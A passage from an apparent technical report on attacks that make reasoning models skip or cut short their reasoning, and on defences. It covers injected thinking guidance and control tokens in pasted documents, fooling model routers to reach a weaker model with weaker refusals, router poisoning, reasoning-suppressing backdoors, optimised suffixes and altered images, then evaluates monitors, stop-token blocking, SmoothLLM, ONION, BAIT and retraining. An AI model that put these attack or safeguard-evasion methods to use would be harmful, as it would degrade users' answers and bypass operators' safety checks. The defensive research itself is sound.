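| What sets the amount | Example | Can untrusted text reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| A setting in the request | Claude's effort level | Not directly, because it is separate from the messages |
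| The model's judgement | Claude's adaptive thinking | Yes, because the model reads the whole request |
| A router | GPT-5 at its release | Yes, if the router reads the user's message |
| A switch in the prompt | Qwen3's control tokens | Yes, if the application lets the switch through |

Anthropic's Claude models combine the first two. According to *Steering thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers, the model assesses each request and decides whether to think and how much. The developer can set an effort level to guide that decision. At the default level, high, Claude almost always thinks, but at lower levels it may skip thinking on simpler problems, according to *Adaptive thinking*, a guide from Amazon's cloud service, AWS. An attacker who makes a hard request look simple would therefore probably succeed more often when the developer has set a low level.

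A web page that the model reads can't change the effort setting. But Anthropic tells developers they can adjust thinking for a single turn by adding guidance to the newest user message, so Claude responds to ordinary text about how much to think. Many applications paste emails or web pages into that same message, which mixes strangers' text with the developer's. No one seems to have tested whether Claude would follow guidance about thinking from a pasted document.

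A control token in the prompt can switch off Qwen3's thinking. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B scored 63 percent on AIME 2024 with thinking on and 24 percent with it off. The model still wrote about 4,000 tokens per problem with thinking off, compared with 11,000 with it on, so the switch only partly suppresses reasoning. An attacker who put the token in a retrieved document might cause a similar drop in accuracy if the model obeyed it there.

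No one appears to have repeated the Think Less test on newer models. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that reasoning models of the time were not robust against manipulation of how long they think. *Uncovering Why LLMs Fail* (2026) considers attacks such as false premises, wrong intermediate results, and prompts that force an early answer or discourage checking.

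### Fooling the router

If a router decides which model handles each request, an attacker can reduce the reasoning without persuading the main model of anything. Fortune (2025) reported that when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, a router sent each request to one of several variants, some weaker and cheaper than others. If the router wrongly judges a request to be easy, it may choose a variant that reasons less.

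Adversa AI, a security company, claimed that certain phrases in a prompt made GPT-5's router choose a weaker model, which would then answer harmful requests that the stronger one refused. SecurityWeek reported the claim but described the routing process as opaque. An outsider can't easily confirm which model answered, so the claim is weaker evidence than a test on a router whose choices the researchers can see.

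*Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025) describes an early test in which researchers added a short string to a query so that the router would send it to the strong model instead of the weak one. The attack was highly successful, even when the researchers prepared the string on a different router from the one they attacked. Answers improved when the strong model was much better than the weak one, so a customer might use the attack to get better answers at the lower price. The router is a classifier, and the same kind of search could in principle push its score the other way, sending queries to the weak model. *RerouteGuard* (2026) lists this as one of three dangers, along with higher costs and diversion to a model with weaker safeguards.

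An attacker could also corrupt the router over time, because some operators retrain their routers on past requests and results. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) warns that an attacker might bias later versions of the router by sending many chosen queries and observing which model answers. If the router learned to treat a type of hard question as easy, it could send other users' questions of that type to a weaker model, even though their prompts contained nothing unusual.

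## How can early stopping be detected and prevented?

An operator can watch the output for early stops, temporarily block the stop token, clean the input or retrain the model. Zhu and colleagues tested five defences against their own attacks, which make a model skip its reasoning. The other defences in the table are either proposals or supported only by tests against different attacks.

| Defence | Meant for | Status |
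|---|---|---|
| Flagging short reasoning | Suppression and truncation | Proposed; one report of failure, without figures |
| Minimum reasoning length | Suppression and early truncation | Proposed |
| Treating special tokens in untrusted text as ordinary characters | Markers written into the prompt | Proposed |
| Filtering out unnatural words (ONION) | Backdoor triggers | Tested |
| Random changes to the prompt (SmoothLLM) | Optimised suffixes | Tested |
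| Second run with reasoning enforced | Suppression and truncation | Proposed |
| Thinking recovery alignment | Edited templates, suffixes and backdoors | Tested |
| Further training on clean examples | Backdoors | Tested |
| Scanning the model (BAIT) | Backdoors | Tested |
| Adversarially trained image encoder | Altered images | Tested against wrong answers, not early stops |
| Stating the main evidence early | Truncation | Proposed |

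### Watching for short reasoning

The Think Less attack shortens a model's reasoning, which the operator can see. Zaremba and colleagues therefore suggest a monitor that flags requests on which the model used unusually little computation, but they report no test of one. Wang and colleagues found that a simple check of the output raised too many false alarms to work against their image attack, though they give no figures. A model needs no chain of thought for a simple image, so a missing rationale doesn't prove an attack.

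A monitor's false alarms can far outnumber its correct ones, as an invented example shows. Suppose a service handles 100,000 requests a day, and 100 of them carry an attack. The monitor flags 95 percent of the attacks. It also flags 5 percent of the ordinary requests, because they were easy and the model answered them quickly. The monitor therefore raises 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so only about one alarm in 54 points to an attack.

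In general, let b be the share of requests that carry an attack, h the share of attacks that the monitor flags, and f the share of ordinary requests that it flags. Then

P(attack | alarm) = h·b / (h·b + f·(1 − b))

Even if a detector caught every attack, only one alarm in 51 would be correct. Lowering the false positive rate f from 5 to 0.1 percent would make almost half the alarms correct.

To lower f that far, the monitor must account for how much reasoning a question should take. In Liu and Wang's tests, the same model averaged 236 tokens on school mathematics and 8,472 on competition problems. A chain cut off at 2,000 tokens is far too short for a typical competition problem but more than eight times the average length for a school problem. A fixed threshold can therefore catch suppression but will miss much truncation. A threshold that varies by question requires an estimate of difficulty,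 and an attacker might make a hard question look easy, as with a router.

Even a perfect check for missing reasoning would overlook some attacked inputs. When Wang and colleagues attacked MiniGPT4 on A-OKVQA, the model still wrote a rationale for 5.35 percent of the samples. A monitor also has to measure the reasoning and the answer separately. In the flooding attack by Cui and Zuo, the reasoning spills into the answer, so the total length would look normal. A length monitor would also miss their earlier attack, but a check for empty answers would catch it.

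### Forbidding an early stop

The operator can prevent an early stop by setting the stop token's logit to minus infinity for the first n tokens, which gives that token a probability of zero after the softmax. The attacker's input can't undo this, because the software changes the logit after the model has computed it. Inside the reasoning block, the software has to block both the end-of-thinking token and EOS, or the attacker could use the unblocked one to end the reasoning.

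In the earlier worked example, an attack gave the stop token a probability of 0.005 at every step, and the model finished stating the deciding fact at token 600. Expected accuracy was 29 percent. If the software blocks the stop token for the first 500 tokens, the model can stop before the fact only during the next 100. It then reaches the fact 61 percent of the time, and expected accuracy rises to 70 percent.

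This assumes that the model spends the first 500 tokens on useful reasoning, but it may fill them with blank lines, repetition or an early answer. Blocking the stop token only makes the other tokens proportionally more likely. If the stop token has a probability of 0.9 and the runner-up, a line break, has 0.04, blocking the stop token raises the line break's probability to 0.4. Koh and colleagues saw a related problem when they prevented models from writing a second end-of-thinking token. The answers grew longer and accuracy fell.

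Budget forcing adds "Wait" when the model would otherwise stop, which encourages further reasoning. Wu and colleagues did not test it against attacks on the stop token.

A minimum length gives little protection to a prompted rationale. The model can write its answer sentence first and fill the remaining tokens afterwards.

A minimum reasoning length also costs the operator money on every easy question. A minimum of 500 tokens would more than double the average reasoning on the school problems mentioned above. An attacker could exploit the rule by sending trivial requests, each of which would make the model generate at least 500 tokens at the operator's expense.

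DeepSeek's change to its chat template is a much weaker defense than a minimum reasoning length, because it only forces the model to open the reasoning block. Zhu and colleagues adapted their backdoor by removing the opening marker from the poisoned examples. The adapted backdoor still suppressed reasoning on 99.4 percent of MATH-500 problems in the smallest R1 model.

### Cleaning the text that goes in

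Software that splits text into tokens may convert the written form of a marker into a special token. If a web page contains the characters of an end-of-thinking marker, the model could receive the actual token. An application can prevent this by encoding untrusted text as plain characters, which splits the marker into several ordinary tokens.

This defence addresses only markers that the attacker writes into the input. It might not have stopped the flooding attack, since DeepSeek's published code already splits the marker used there. It also cannot stop an optimised suffix, which can consist entirely of ordinary tokens. The suffix makes the model produce the marker in its output, and the marker must remain available there for normal use. An altered image has the same effect and contains no text to clean. Illendula and colleagues found that stripping thinking tags is an unreliable defence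 against injected text that imitates a model's thoughts.

Other filters look for text that seems out of place. ONION, a defence against backdoors, removes words one at a time and uses a language model to measure whether the remaining text becomes more natural. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, it detected triggers made of random tokens but only 7 percent of those that were ordinary questions. This kind of filter might also catch optimised suffixes, which often look like gibberish, but Zhu and colleagues tested ONION only on backdoors.

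SmoothLLM was tested against the suffixes. It makes several copies of a prompt (ten in this test), changes random characters in each, and combines the model's responses. A suffix depends on an exact sequence of tokens, and changing one character can alter several of them. The table gives the percentage of problems on which the attack still suppressed reasoning when SmoothLLM changed 2 or 5 percent of the characters.

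| Change to the prompt | R1-1.5B, 2% | R1-1.5B, 5% | R1-7B, 2% | R1-7B, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| Replace one continuous stretch | 84.6 | 73.0 | 22.5 | 9.2 |
| Replace scattered characters | 29.4 | 25.5 | 9.4 | 6.2 |
| Insert scattered characters | 31.3 | 14.2 | 7.0 | 4.0 |

The fall from 97 to 4 percent is larger than the "moderate" reduction that Zhu and colleagues describe. But the test may have been easy for the defence. The starting rates match those of the suffixes tailored to individual problems, which suggests that the test used those suffixes, and they may fail when any part of the problem changes. A shared suffix, which already works on hundreds of different problems, might withstand the defence better. An attacker who expected SmoothLLM could also apply random changes during the search to find a suffix that still works despite them.

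The changes can damage the question too. If a problem contains eight digits and the method replaces 5 percent of its characters, about a third of the copies will have at least one wrong digit. Zhu and colleagues don't report whether the model solved the original problems once it was reasoning again. Ten runs per request also take a lot of compute when the model writes thousands of tokens each time.

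Paraphrasing the whole prompt would disrupt a suffix more thoroughly. But Zaremba and colleagues cite earlier work that found paraphrasing can make a model perform worse, and that an attacker may find an input whose paraphrase restores the attack.

### Running the model again

False alarms matter less if the operator reruns flagged requests instead of refusing them. In the base-rate example, the monitor raises 5,090 alarms a day, so the operator would need about 5 percent more runs. The increase in compute might be somewhat more than 5 percent, since the model would have to reason at length in each extra run.

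Running the model again on the same input helps little. Under greedy decoding, the model stops at the same place again. Under sampling, if an attack has an independent 95 percent chance of success on each run, it defeats both runs about 90 percent of the time. The second run therefore has to differ from the first, and the operator could leave out retrieved documents, change the prompt slightly, block the stop token, or write the first sentence of the reasoning for the model. The SmoothLLM results suggest that changing the prompt would often defeat a tailored suffix.

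Restoring the reasoning helps less when an altered image also pushes the model towards a wrong answer. On A-OKVQA, LLaVA kept 12 percent of its correct answers under the stop-reasoning attack and 36 percent under the answer attack, in which it still produced a rationale. Enforcing a rationale might therefore recover roughly 24 percentage points and still leave most of the answers wrong. The second run would also need a different version of the image, and small changes such as compression may not remove the attack.

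### Retraining the model

Zhu and colleagues propose *thinking recovery alignment*, which trains a model to resume reasoning after it has skipped it. They took the idea from work on models whose refusals depend too heavily on the first few tokens. Each recovery example contains, in order:

1. an empty reasoning block;
2. the beginning of an answer, cut off at a random point;
3. a new reasoning block with the full reasoning;
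4. the complete answer.

The researchers fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-1.5B on a mixture of these examples and normal ones. Success rates fell from 100 percent to 71.2 percent for the edited template and 76.8 percent for the suffix attack, but only to 98.2 percent for the backdoor.

Even that small drop may come from chance variation in the test, because the same paper reports 97.6 percent for its main backdoor on the same model and MATH-500 with no defence. SmoothLLM did better against suffixes on this model, cutting their success to 14.2 percent at best. Recovery training has the advantage of needing no extra runs once the model is in use. Zhu and colleagues don't report how accurate the answers were after the training, so its benefit to users is unclear.

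The backdoor probably survived because the recovery examples, as the paper describes them, do not include its trigger. They teach the model what to do after an empty block in general, while the poisoned examples teach it to respond to the trigger with an empty block and then a complete answer. Training on inputs without the trigger does little to weaken that association.

The same reasoning explains why further training on 50 clean examples barely changed the backdoor's success. The model had learned the backdoor from the attacker's training set, which already contained 240 normal examples, so training on more of them does little to change how it behaves when the trigger appears. Defenders could train the model to reason fully in response to the trigger, but they seldom know what the trigger is.

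Detecting a backdoor in a model is also difficult. Zhu and colleagues applied BAIT, a scanner that looks for abnormal links between a model's tokens, to 24 fine-tuned models, and it did not reliably detect any that carried their backdoor. They suggest that the links look normal because the attack removes the reasoning but preserves the meaning of the answer.

A simpler precaution is to compare the model's weights and chat template with the original developer's published files. This would expose a backdoor or template edit that someone made when repackaging the model, but not a backdoor that came from the developer's own training data.

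### Making the image encoder less sensitive

Adversarial training has two nested steps. For each training input x, a search finds the allowed change δ that does the most harm, and the training then adjusts the weights to reduce that harm:

minimise, over the weights, the average over x of max_δ loss(x + δ)

To protect against early stops, the inner search could look for the change to the image that most raises the probability of the stop token. The encoder, which turns an image into numbers, would then learn to react less to such changes.

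Modestly reducing the encoder's sensitivity could make early stopping much less likely, because the odds of stopping grow exponentially with the stop token's logit. In the earlier estimate, changing every colour value by 4 levels raised that logit by about 6, which would increase a stop probability of 0.1 percent to about 29 percent. If training halved the encoder's sensitivity, the logit would rise by about 3 and the probability would reach only about 2 percent. However, an attacker who could double the perturbation budget would restore the original increase.

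McDonald and colleagues found that adversarially trained encoders made models harder to fool, but they tested attacks meant to cause wrong answers, not early stops. Even large-scale adversarial training leaves many errors. Zaremba and colleagues cite an image classifier trained on about 5 billion examples, which correctly identified 83.9 percent of ordinary ImageNet pictures and 71 percent of attacked ones. The attacker's budget in that test was 4, a quarter of what Wang and colleagues allowed.

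Adversarial training also takes a lot of compute, and the developer has to choose in advance which changes to defend against. A model trained to resist small pixel changes gains no protection against a suffix, and may gain little against a visible patch on the picture.

### Putting the evidence first

A model could state its most important evidence at the start of its reasoning and elaborate afterwards. In the worked example, moving the deciding fact from token 600 to token 40 raises expected accuracy under attack from 29 to 86 percent. This would not help against an attack that suppresses the reasoning completely.

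Instructing a model to state the deciding evidence early should work best when that evidence is already in the input. A model that answers questions about a contract, for example, can quote the relevant clause first. In a long calculation, the model has to work out the deciding result first, so an instruction to state it early would only produce a guess, and the early answers that Mo and colleagues collected were mostly wrong.

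An early guess may also influence the reasoning that follows. Garcia's experiments with early errors suggest that a model that puts its evidence first would depend heavily on getting that evidence right.

### Protection from one attack can help another

Any rule that makes stopping harder also helps a slowdown attack. If an operator subtracts 3 from the stop token's logit at every step, an early-stop attacker has to raise the logit by 3 more than before. But when the model has finished reasoning and would normally stop with a probability of 0.9, it now stops with a probability of 0.31. If it gets the same chance after each further sentence, it stops after about three sentences on average instead of one. A slowdown attacker who would have needed to lower the same logit by 9 now needs to lower it by only 6.

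A cap on length, the usual protection against slowdown attacks, can itself cause early stopping. A cap of 4,000 tokens would cut off the reasoning on many of the competition problems mentioned above, even without an attack.

A chain of reasoning can be useless even when its length falls between a set minimum and maximum. Zaremba and colleagues saw an automated attacker discover what they call a distraction attack, which gets the model to spend its computation on something unrelated to the rules it should be applying. The resulting chain could satisfy any minimum length.

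In *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, Zhang and colleagues try to judge the state of the reasoning as well as its length. Their system, RADAR, distinguishes direct answers, useful reflection, excessive reflection and endless loops. It measures how much attention the model pays to the prompt, and how similarly it distributes attention over words that appear in both the prompt and its own output. A small classifier combines the trend in the first measure, the level of the second and the length of the text so far, and makes a new judgement each time that length doubles.

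Across five models, the classifier scored an average of 89.8 percent. If each case has one label, this is the share of cases it labelled correctly. When RADAR detects excessive reflection or a loop with enough confidence, it shifts the model's attention towards the pattern seen in normal requests instead of cutting the reasoning off. This lowered the rate of endless loops by an average of 9.8 percentage points and largely preserved performance on ordinary requests. Using RADAR requires access to the model's attention values, so customers who use a model through a commercial interface can't add it themselves.

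RADAR would not stop an attack that suppresses reasoning, because it intervenes only against excessive reflection and loops. It classifies a definite answer without reflection as direct answering, whether or not the answer is correct. To stop such an attack, it would also have to detect when a question needs more reasoning than the model has given it.
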